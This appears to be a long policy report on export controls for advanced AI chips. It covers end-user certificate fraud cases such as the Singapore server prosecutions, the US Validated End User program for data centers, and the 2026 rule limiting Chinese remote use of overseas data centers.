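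In 2003 Asher Karni, an electronics dealer in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from the United States. These switches are used in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also set off a nuclear weapon. Karni said they were for a hospital in Soweto. They needed an export license for Pakistan but not for South Africa. After an anonymous tip, American agents had the manufacturer disable the first batch and followed it through South Africa to Pakistan. Karni pleaded guilty and received a three-year prison sentence in 2005. US prosecutors also charged the Pakistani buyer, who never stood trial in the United States.

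After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maxim Marchenko, a Russian living in Hong Kong, bought tiny screens from American distributors. Militaries use such screens in rifle scopes and night-vision goggles. Marchenko's group said the screens were for medical microscopes in China, Hong Kong and elsewhere, but they were for customers in Russia. US prosecutors announced charges in September 2023, and a New York court sentenced Marchenko to three years in prison in July 2024. In response to similar diversions, the EU has required exporters of certain goods to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts.

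SIPRI and similar organizations have studied certificates more systematically, but mostly for weapons. Bromley and Griffiths found that documents could be easy to forge, that some contained false or incomplete information, and that officials often checked them poorly. The Small Arms Survey (2008), a Geneva research project's yearbook, found that the ten leading exporters made too little use of delivery verification and largely did not monitor how buyers used the arms. These findings may not fully apply to AI servers. Rifles are much easier to hide than data centers, but arms buyers are more often governments, which embassies can easily identify.

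### The Singapore prosecutions

The largest public test of end-user promises about AI servers began with an anonymous tip. On February 26, 2025, police and customs officers in Singapore raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud.

Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were senior officers of Aperia, a group of technology companies. Prosecutors accuse them of lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) describes a March 2025 charge concerning a promise to Super Micro, an American server maker, not to transfer the servers to anyone beyond the authorized consignee or end users. That month prosecutors valued the transactions in the case at $390 million, according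 to *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (Reuters, 2025).

In April 2026 prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, and in July they added charges against all four people and charged four companies. The main allegation, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), is that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user.

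The third man charged in 2025, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Police allege that Li told Super Micro it would hold the servers and lease them to others. That promise would have allowed many users, as long as the company kept the servers.

Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Police have seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which Wei allegedly bought partly with the proceeds. Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all charges. Their lawyers said in July that the authorities should take "regulatory flux" into account, and that the deals had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

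Prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, in November 2026. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi faces 41 charges, one for each transaction.

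These charges accuse Shi of consenting to money laundering by the two companies (CNA, *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*, 2026), not of signing a false certificate. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the benefits of Aperia's fraud (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

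If the courts accept this theory, a later buyer that promised the supplier nothing could still commit a crime by acquiring the servers, if it had reason to believe that someone had obtained them by fraud, such as a false end-user statement. The EAR also continue to apply to a chip as it changes hands, but Singapore would be applying its own criminal law, with local courts and police to enforce it.

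By mid-November the case involved five people and six companies, and no court had convicted any of them. It is also unclear where all the servers went. Investigators traced servers to Malaysia, and police have looked into whether they were sent on from there. Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, reports an allegation that the accused rerouted servers to China. The Singapore police do not make that allegation in their statements on the charges. The fraud charges don't depend on it, because prosecutors have to show that Aperia was not going to be the end user, which is easier than proving who was.

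Even so, they may need records from abroad. The Ministry of Home Affairs said police could not rely on companies' declarations alone and had to compare them with records in the countries the servers came from and went to. It complained that Super Micro's cooperation was limited and that the US authorities had provided little help despite repeated requests since July 2025. That complaint arose from the investigation of Megaspeed, another Singapore company, but the problem applies to any certificate for goods that cross several borders. The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that the two governments are now setting up a mechanism to help enforce the American controls.

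### When the seller's own people help

Prosecutors in Singapore treat the server makers as victims of the lie, but a separate American case concerns people who worked for the seller. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the indictment of Wally Liaw, a co-founder of a US server maker; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro.

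According to the indictment, the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers and send them on to China. They and the company's executives allegedly produced false documents naming it as the end user so that the manufacturer's staff would approve the sales. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The group also allegedly tried to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and a Commerce Department inspector about servers that were already gone.

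Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro says it is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

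If the allegations are true, better forms could not have prevented the certificates from failing. A compliance department assumes that its own colleagues want to know the truth when it reads a certificate, but here a senior executive allegedly wanted the sale to go through and knew what paperwork the department would expect. A check by someone outside the sales chain is more useful in such a case, though outsiders can also be targets for deception, as in this inspection.

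### Whether an unchecked certificate is worthless

Skeptics can point out that no official discovered any of these diversions by reading a certificate. A letter exposed the Toshiba sale, a tip exposed the spark gaps, intelligence agencies tracked the centrifuges, and another tip started the Singapore investigation. In a 2007 statement on dual-use goods, the Wassenaar countries agreed that certificates are essential but cannot replace a full risk assessment by licensing officials and the exporter. A study published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, similarly concluded that certificates for arms work only as part of a broader system.

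The skeptics are right that a written promise won't stop a buyer that intends to divert $100 million worth of servers. Such a buyer will readily sign, and the signature may even help it by reassuring the seller. We can't tell from known cases how often this happens, because most of them came to light only when somebody talked.

End-user certificates are still useful as evidence. Prosecutors based the fraud charges on what the suppliers were told about the end user, not on the shipment of the servers from Singapore to Malaysia. Without a statement to the suppliers, there would have been no basis for those charges, and probably no money-laundering charges against later buyers either. A certificate also records what the buyer claimed and when, which makes it harder for a manager to say afterwards that everyone understood the goods were for resale. It can also help prosecutors against a seller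 whose own emails contradict a certificate in its files.

These benefits depend on the government being able to reach the person who signed. Singapore could arrest Aperia's officers and freeze a house, but none of the six people still under investigation in the Megaspeed case has been in Singapore since the investigation began. A shell company with a rented office and a director abroad can sign the same certificate as an established data center, but it has much less to lose if the certificate is found to be false.

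## Approving a buyer in advance: the Validated End User program and its data-center version

The Validated End User (VEU) program lets a company that plans to buy American chips for years prove itself to the US government once, rather than before every order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) examines the company and, if satisfied, publishes its name, its addresses and the items it may receive. Exporters can then ship those items to those addresses without applying for a license. In return, the company accepts much closer scrutiny of its business than an ordinary buyer faces, keeps records for BIS, and agrees to let US officials inspect its sites.

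The program also puts the buyer in direct contact with BIS. Under an ordinary license, the Texan server maker has to pass the conditions on to the data center in Johor. In the VEU program, someone with authority to bind the data center signs a statement that it will follow the rules and allow inspections. BIS states its conditions in the approval letter, so the data center would have difficulty claiming later that it hadn't been told about them.

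However, a mistaken approval can do more damage under the VEU program than under an individual license. If BIS misjudges a buyer when reviewing a license application, the damage is limited to the shipments in that application. VEU status has no fixed end date, so a buyer that fooled the reviewers could go on receiving chips from any number of exporters until BIS noticed.

### The 2007 program

BIS created the program in June 2007, in the same rule that tightened controls on goods for the Chinese military. BIS wanted to make trade easier for civilian customers with good records and harder for military customers. China was the first eligible country, and India followed a few months later.

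The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to approve. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense and Energy have seats, with other agencies joining when appropriate. The committee must be unanimous to approve a company or add items to its list, so one department can keep a buyer out, but a majority is enough to remove a company or an item. In ordinary licensing, by contrast, BIS treats a silent department as having no objection, and a department that objects may have to appeal through several committees.

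The factors the committee considers are in section 748.15 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In the version BIS published in the Federal Register (2024), they include whether the company has kept exclusively to appropriate uses, has obeyed US export controls, and can meet the program's requirements, as well as which companies it has relationships with. The committee also considers whether it needs to visit the company before approving it. It takes the buyer's country into account, including that country's export controls and its support for the international groups that coordinate them. BIS has not said how much any of these factors counts, so an applicant can't work out its chances in advance.

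Chinese companies may use the items they receive under the program only for civil purposes, while Indian companies may also use them for military purposes. Neither may use them for activities that Part 744 of the EAR restricts, such as work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

An approval can be narrow. Boeing's composites plant in Tianjin could receive certain machine tools only if they were accurate to no better than 13 microns, and only at one street address. In October 2024, 17 years after the program began, its list contained just ten companies in China and one in India. Many companies probably didn't need licenses often enough to make applying worthwhile.

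### Early criticism

BIS approved the first five companies, all in China, in October 2007. In January 2008 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks weapons-related trade, argued that two of them were too close to China's arms industry. One was the Tianjin composites plant, which Boeing then owned jointly with the American company Hexcel and AVIC I, a Chinese state company that also made military aircraft. The other was the Shanghai chipmaker Hua Hong NEC.

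A plant can do no military work even if one of its shareholders makes fighter jets, and Boeing had its own reasons to monitor the machines in Tianjin. But the critics raised a reasonable concern about verification. BIS had chosen to stop reviewing individual orders, so it needed another way to find out what these companies did with their equipment.

In September 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Commerce had no agreement with the Chinese government on visits to validated end users, and recommended suspending the program in China until it did. The companies had consented to inspections, but American officials also needed the Chinese government's permission to conduct them on its territory. Commerce continued the program, and the two governments agreed on procedures for the visits in January 2009.

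SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was another of the first five companies. In December 2020 BIS put it on the Entity List because of its alleged ties to China's military industry. The listing shows that approvals can become out of date, so BIS has to keep reviewing them. The committee may still have been right in 2007, since both SMIC and American policy changed afterward.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) removed more companies from the Validated End User program and also added companies to the Entity List.

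### Three chip plants lose their status

The most valuable VEU approvals went to South Korean companies. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, where Samsung and SK hynix had large memory-chip plants. BIS gave both companies temporary permission to keep importing equipment, and a year later it greatly expanded their VEU approvals.

Most companies on the list could receive only items with certain classification numbers, but Samsung's plant in Xi'an could now receive any item subject to the EAR that it needed to make NAND, the type of memory used for storage. SK hynix's plant in Wuxi got the same treatment for DRAM, a computer's working memory. The main exception was extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, the most advanced machines for printing patterns on chips.

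In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the committee had decided to remove both plants from the program. It also removed a plant in Dalian that was still listed under Intel's name, although Intel had sold it to SK hynix. The removals took effect on December 31.

BIS called the plants' status a loophole that gave them an unfair advantage over competitors that had to apply for licenses. It did not accuse the plants of diverting anything. It said it would license what they needed to keep running, but not expansions or upgrades, and it expected about 1,000 more license applications a year. At the end of 2025, according to press reports, the US government approved annual licenses for Samsung and SK hynix to bring in equipment during 2026.

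An annual license gives a plant a year of predictable supply and lets BIS change the terms every year. That makes it less attractive to a company deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on a plant that will run for decades. The removals also showed that a validated end user can lose its status without breaking any rule, which matters to a data-center operator deciding whether to apply.

### The data-center rule of October 2024

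By 2024 exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a few dozen countries, including the Gulf states, which wanted to build very large data centers. BIS responded by creating a second form of VEU status, which took effect on October 2. It renamed the original program "General VEU" and called the new one "Data Center VEU". The main differences are:

| | General VEU | Data Center VEU |
|---|---|---|
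| Eligible places | China and India | Anywhere that advanced chips need a license, except countries under a US arms embargo |
| Eligible items | The items on each company's list | Items that need a license and are necessary for a data center |
| Where the company may use them | At its own facility, or one it effectively controls | At its own facility in an authorized place |
| Transfers within the country | Allowed to validated end users | Only to another authorized site of the same company |
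| Regular reports | Annual, from companies that reexport to it | Every six months, from those companies and from the data center |

Eligibility depends on where chips need a license, so the list of eligible places changes whenever BIS changes its license requirements. An ordinary Malaysian data center did not need the program in 2024 because it could buy the chips without a license. It has needed a license since November 2026.

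Besides chips, the eligible items include the servers and networking equipment a data center needs, some of which is controlled because of its encryption. BIS excluded the "600 series" of military goods and any items controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons.

An exporter or the operator itself can apply. The application must include the basic information that BIS asks of every VEU candidate, such as the company's owners, its addresses, the items it wants and what it will do with them. A data center must also provide:

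- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it or there are other exceptional circumstances
- any business with governments, armed forces or companies on BIS's restricted lists
- its physical security and its rules on which employees can enter the building or log in
- its cybersecurity, monitoring and incident-response plans, and how it verifies its cloud customers' identities and controls their access
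- a description of its network and its service providers
- a "technology control plan" that explains how much computing power each use requires
- its plan for keeping Chinese equipment and suppliers out
- its export-control training and compliance procedures

Cloud companies may find the customer list the hardest part, because their customers come and go and the names of potential customers are among their most sensitive commercial information. But BIS would learn little from inspecting a data center's locks and cameras without knowing who was going to use the computers.

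The regulation requires a plan to keep out all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors, but BIS's introduction to the rule refers only to "prohibited" technology and vendors. Read literally, the regulation would exclude Chinese power supplies and cooling pumps as well as network switches, and few data centers in Southeast Asia could comply. An operator would need to ask BIS which version it means.

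BIS expected only about ten applications. It estimated the paperwork at the standard 29.4 minutes per submission, which can't be realistic for an application that includes a cybersecurity plan and a customer list.

### What the host government promises

When BIS announced the program, it said that the country hosting the data center would also have to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. An operator that wants VEU status therefore has to persuade its own government to talk to the Commerce and State Departments.

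It makes sense to involve the host government, because an operator can promise to admit American inspectors but can't give them visas or stop the local police from turning them away, which is the problem GAO found in China. It also can't promise that customs officers will look for smuggled servers, or that the country's intelligence service will never demand access to the machines. BIS said the government's assurances could also cover the country's own export controls and its participation in international control regimes.

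The legal basis for these assurances is weak. In its introduction to the 2024 rule, BIS says an interested operator's government "will need" to make them, but in its press release it says only that the program "may include" them. Section 748.15 requires the committee to consider the country's export controls but doesn't mention the assurances. BIS could therefore probably waive them for a particular country without changing the regulation.

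Government promises are also hard to enforce. BIS can't fine a government that breaks them. BIS can stop approving data centers in that country, but this would punish operators that had done nothing wrong, and the State Department may have other reasons to avoid a dispute. In the Gulf, where the state often has a stake in the operator, the government has more power to make the operator comply but less reason to report violations.

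Good relations between two governments are not enough to authorize exports. In September 2024 the United States recognized the United Arab Emirates as a Major Defense Partner, a status only India shared at the time. But according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), this designation did not authorize any exports under the EAR.

Governments can also support promises between companies. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding security agreement that they had worked out in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Such an agreement gives Microsoft contractual rights against G42 but doesn't let BIS enforce it.

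### After approval

If the committee approves a data center, BIS sends a letter that lists the items the data center may receive and the conditions it must meet. BIS says it will adapt the conditions to the risks of each case. Its examples include maintaining certain security measures, denying access to people who work for restricted companies or countries, and capping the computing power provided to those companies or countries. BIS also adds the data center's name and location to the public list in the EAR.

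Before the first shipment, the exporter must get a certificate from the data center about how it will use the items. The exporter must also tell the data center in writing which items in each shipment come under the VEU approval, though one notice can cover several shipments. The notice matters because a data center may hold some servers that arrived under VEU status and others that didn't, and different rules may apply to each group.

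Every six months the data center reports its inventory, when items arrived and who received them, how it is using its computing power, and who its customers are and what they use that power for. BIS can compare the inventory with exporters' filings. If exporters report shipping 2,000 servers and the data center reports 1,900, BIS knows there is a problem.

A dishonest operator would report 2,000. BIS would then have to send someone to count them, which is why consent to on-site reviews is an important part of the program. Even an honest report can come long after a theft. If someone steals servers on July 1, the first regular report to cover that date is due on January 15, 198 days later, because the report due on July 15 covers only the period up to June 30. The operator must report important changes promptly, but it may not have noticed the theft.

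The data center can't sell or lend the equipment to another company in the same country under its VEU approval. It can move servers between its own buildings only if BIS has authorized both buildings. This closes a gap in ordinary licensing, which lets the ultimate consignee change its address within the country without telling BIS. The data center needs specific authorization to send equipment abroad.

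The government can revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part. Section 748.15 does not list the grounds for doing so. Obvious grounds would include a false statement in the application, a broken condition or a refused inspection, but the Korean plants lost their status because of a change in policy.

Losing VEU status stops new shipments under the program but doesn't remove equipment that has already arrived. The threat of revocation probably works better against a chip plant than against a data center, because a chip plant constantly needs spare parts and materials. A data center also has to replace broken parts, but it can run most of its chips for years without another delivery. An operator that has just received its last big order therefore has less to fear from losing its status, though BIS can still penalize it for violations.

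A data center's conditions, like those on an ordinary license, also lapse if BIS stops requiring a license for the chips, even if no one has withdrawn the data center's approval. BIS can still review the data center's old records.

### Universal and national approvals

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the October 2024 rule after only about three and a half months. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license worldwide for top-end chips, which made VEU status much more valuable. The rule also split the data-center authorization in two, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

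A universal VEU was a company from the United States or certain allied and partner countries. With a single authorization, it could build data centers anywhere except in countries under a US arms embargo. A national VEU could come from any country not under an embargo, but could build only in locations BIS had authorized.

Both kinds faced limits on how much computing power they could put in one place. A universal VEU had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and its closest allies, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A national VEU could install a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5.06 billion in each country by the end of 2027. For the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, that is:

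5,064,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 320,000 chips

Under the October 2024 rule, the committee was supposed to examine each data center, including its fences, network and customers. A universal VEU could choose new sites itself, so BIS would have relied mainly on the company's general standards. That is reasonable for a large cloud company that runs all its data centers in much the same way, but it would have given BIS less chance to notice a bad landlord or a suspicious main customer at a particular site.

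BIS published guidelines for both kinds of applicant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, an operator needed a track record of complying with US export law, respecting human rights, and maintaining good physical, cyber and personnel security, or at least a credible plan to do so.

*New BIS License Types* (2025), a Census Bureau notice, announced two new codes that exporters could use to record such shipments in the government's filing system: C76 for universal VEUs and C77 for national ones.

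The new system never really started. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15, 2025 as the general compliance date and January 15, 2026 as the date for the baseline security obligations. On May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the whole rule.

### What remains after the rescission

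The announcement did not change the regulations. The guidelines for universal and national VEUs were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, more than a year after BIS said it would not enforce the rule that created them. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. An operator seeking VEU status in this period had little reason to believe that BIS would apply the published requirements.

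On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes" made by the AI Diffusion Rule. It also amended Part 748 of the EAR, which contains the VEU program. The universal and national forms existed only because of the AI Diffusion Rule, so they most likely no longer exist. BIS had created the Data Center VEU in a separate rule three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rescission did not require it to abolish the program altogether.

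Section 748.15 is most likely back to roughly its October 2024 form, with one General VEU and one Data Center VEU. This is not certain, because BIS did not mention validated end users in its summary of the November rule, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS as removing "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule. An operator should check the amended regulation with BIS before spending months on an application.

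If the October 2024 version is in force, it could be more useful now than when BIS wrote it. The November rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. American companies there are exempt if their suppliers file reports, so the program would mainly help local operators.

### No known approvals

No public record shows that BIS has ever approved a data center under the program. BIS said it would name approved data centers in the EAR, so an approval should be easy to find. The list included none in October 2024, but the program had only just begun. The best-known changes to the list since then have been removals.

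Large buyers got their chips in other ways. In November 2025 Commerce authorized sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Since July 2026, approved companies in the Emirates have not needed a license. That arrangement resembles the VEU program because the government approves buyers by name, but it covers only one country and came out of negotiations between the two governments. Morgan Lewis mentions a 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centers planned for Abu Dhabi, a project too important to both governments to depend on an ordinary application to a committee.

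Bad timing probably explains much of the lack of approvals. A careful operator might have needed several months to prepare its application and involve its government. By then BIS had replaced the program with a more complicated one, which a new administration was about to abandon. The requirements may also have deterred operators, especially since they could still apply for an ordinary license without providing a list of potential customers.

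There is no evidence on how well the program works for data centers. The General VEU's record is of limited help because its members were mostly factories, which can't rent out an etching machine over the internet to unknown customers in another country, as a data center can with its chips.

### A hypothetical application

Suppose the October 2024 rules apply and the data center in Johor wants to buy 2,000 servers, each with eight H200s, over three years. That is 16,000 chips, with a combined TPP of about 253 million. The operator would need a license for each batch or one large license for all of them, so it applies for VEU status instead.

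Malaysia is eligible because advanced chips need a license there and it is not under a US arms embargo. The reviewers look at the owners first. The company is Malaysian, but one of its directors also sits on the board of a firm on the Entity List. That does not automatically disqualify the company, since the rule only requires it to disclose such relationships. But the Defense Department could vote no unless the director resigns, and that vote alone would block approval.

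The customer list has 40 current and 15 potential customers, including a video company in Singapore whose parent is in Shenzhen. The committee could ask the operator to drop this company or accept a limit on how much computing power the company gets. If the company has already promised to rent a third of the data center, the operator may not be able to pay for the servers without that rent.

Next the reviewers look at how much computing power each use requires. The operator says that a Malaysian software company will need 4,000 chips for 90 days to train a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb puts the work at about six operations per parameter per token:

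6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H200 can theoretically do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or about 396 trillion per chip. At that rate, the job would take 4,000 chips about 46 days.

The operator has asked for nearly twice that. The reason may be innocent, since developers run experiments before the main training run and sometimes have to start again. But the Energy Department, whose laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, could reasonably ask what the chips will be doing for the other 44 days. If the operator can't explain, the committee could approve fewer chips or none.

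To pass the security review, an operator with Chinese network switches in its data center would have to replace them, and perhaps its power equipment too if BIS reads the rule literally. Putting the new servers in a separate building with its own network might be cheaper, but the application would have to describe that arrangement and give the building's address.

The operator also needs help from the Malaysian government. Malaysia has a good argument, because since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or transship high-end American AI chips. But its officials may not want to promise access for American inspectors on behalf of one private company, or they may want something in return, so the operator could wait for months even with a perfect application.

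If the committee approves, the operator can order from any exporter, and the Texan server maker no longer has to apply for a license to supply it. But the operator could not use its VEU status to sell 40 old servers to the company across town two years later. It would need separate permission, as it would if it had bought the servers under an ordinary license.

A refusal would not create a new license requirement or make the operator ineligible for ordinary licenses. The Texan company could apply the next day for a license for the first 100 servers. But officials from the same four departments would handle that application, and they would already know about the director, the customer in Singapore and the unexplained 44 days.

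## Limiting what a data center does with its chips

Unlike a chipmaker, which needs machines in its own factory, an AI developer can use chips remotely. Suppose the 100 servers reach Johor and stay there. An official could find all 800 chips in their racks and still not know that a company in Shenzhen was using every one of them over the internet.

Until November 19, 2026, this was usually legal. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) relays Wall Street Journal reporting that giant data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

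### Why renting was not exporting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that cloud computing was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity doesn't ship or transmit any controlled item to its customer. The customer sends in data and gets results back, while the computer stays where it is.

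BIS treated software similarly. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could let foreigners use a program on its US server without exporting it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

This reading of "export" was reasonable, but BIS wrote the 2022 chip controls to limit what Chinese developers could compute, and who owns the hardware hardly matters for that purpose. The result by early 2026 was that BIS asked about remote users when a company wanted to sell chips to Shanghai, but a Malaysian data center could buy better chips without a license and rent them to the same users.

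### How the rule reaches a rental

Under the November rule, renting out a chip is still not an export, but someone who ships or transfers the chip may now need a license because of who will rent it. Wiley Rein notes that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. Some accounts, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), overstate the rule by describing it as treating remote access as an export.

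The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license when the exporter, reexporter or transferor has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center, in any country, that supplies significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The D:5 countries include China, Russia and Iran, but most of the customers that matter here are Chinese. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP).

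The seller's knowledge is judged as of the time of the transaction. Knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller could not claim ignorance if the data center's brochure named a large Beijing AI company as its main tenant.

The operator has duties too. Suppose the data center in Johor has only Malaysian customers when its servers arrive, and a year later it signs a contract to give ByteDance 780 of the chips. This change in end use counts as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license even though the servers haven't moved. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that bought them secondhand.

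Having mostly foreign computers doesn't exempt an operator from section 744.24. The EAR usually don't cover a foreign-made product with only a small share of American parts, but this section sets no minimum share.

The rule depends on an export, reexport or in-country transfer, so it seems to leave out chips that have never left the United States. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 1,000 H200s in Virginia. Congress may deal with remote access more directly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the Remote Access Security Act among upcoming bills.

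The rule's separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

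That exemption does not apply under section 744.24. An American cloud company in Johor can receive 10,000 H200s without a license if they are for its ordinary customers, but a supplier that knows 1,000 of them are for Tencent needs one. In Norway, where an ordinary buyer needs no license, a large Chinese customer would create a license requirement.

BIS says it will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. It could therefore approve a Chinese customer on the condition that the operator caps the customer's capacity or keeps records of the customer's use. An operator that stays below the threshold in Norway has no license, so BIS can't impose such conditions on it.

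### The threshold in chips

The H200's TPP of 15,832 is for the version that server makers install in groups of eight. The number of these chips that reaches the threshold is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

An operator can therefore let Chinese customers use up to 757 H200s. The 100 servers in Johor have a total TPP of 12,665,600, so the data center is over the limit if Chinese customers use all of them, but under it if a Malaysian bank takes six and Chinese customers use the rest.

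The count varies a lot between models, and even between versions of the same model. These figures use the dense rates implied by Nvidia's specifications:

| Nvidia chip | Dense operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 NVL, a slower version for ordinary servers | 835.5 trillion at 16 bits | 13,368 | 898 |
| H200, standard version | 989.5 trillion at 16 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
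| B200 | 2,250 trillion at 16 bits | 36,000 | 334 |
| Each processor in a GB300 rack | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 |

Two hundred GB300 processors total exactly 12,000,000, which is allowed because the restriction applies only above that number. The processors come in racks of 72, so an operator could give Chinese customers two full racks but not three. Unless BIS raises the threshold, the number of processors allowed will keep falling as chips get faster.

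The threshold is low for a modern AI data center. Ninety-five H200 servers draw about a megawatt, and many new sites use hundreds. The threshold is also less than half of an allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let most buyers receive chips with a TPP of up to 26,900,000 a year without a license, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H200s. But the allowance would have limited what a buyer could receive in a year, while the new threshold limits what Chinese customers can use.

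A developer with 757 H200s could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, in about 153 days. This estimate assumes the same efficiency as DeepSeek, which reported that training V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on chips that do arithmetic as fast as an H200. The strongest models of 2026 need far more computing power, so the threshold is a much more serious obstacle to training them.

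TPP measures how fast chips are, not how long a customer uses them. If BIS counts a customer's peak capacity, a Chinese company that rents 1,500 H200s for a weekend puts the data center over the limit, while one that rents 750 all year does not. An operator that sells computing by the hour needs to know whether BIS will count this way.

The operator also needs to know whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, a data center could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H200s each. The word "aggregate" suggests that the limit covers all Chinese customers combined, and a careful operator would count them that way.

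### When several data centers count as one

An operator could avoid any limit on a single data center by splitting its chips among several buildings, so the rule also counts the combined capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose an operator rents 300 H200s to Chinese customers at each of three sites. Each site alone has a TPP of about 4.7 million. If the sites are linked, their combined TPP is about 14.2 million and the operator needs a license.

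But cloud companies link their sites for ordinary reasons. They copy data to a second city in case the first loses power, and they move work around when one site is busy. The government might therefore count a company's 20 small data centers as one, even if no customer ever uses more than one at a time. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and says the threshold and the method of aggregation are key issues for comments on the rule.

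Operators can't be certain where they stand until BIS explains how much networking makes a link.

### What an operator has to find out

Under the rule, data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to check whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. In practice, an operator has to know:

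- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- who else owns or controls the customer
- who will use the chips if the customer is a reseller
- how much capacity all the relevant customers have at all linked sites

The video company in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen is easy to classify because its ultimate parent is Chinese. A Singapore startup with a Chinese minority shareholder is harder. The shareholder doesn't by itself make the startup's headquarters or parent Chinese, but the operator still has to find out about the shareholder. Companies can also move their headquarters, as the AI company Manus did from China to Singapore in 2025.

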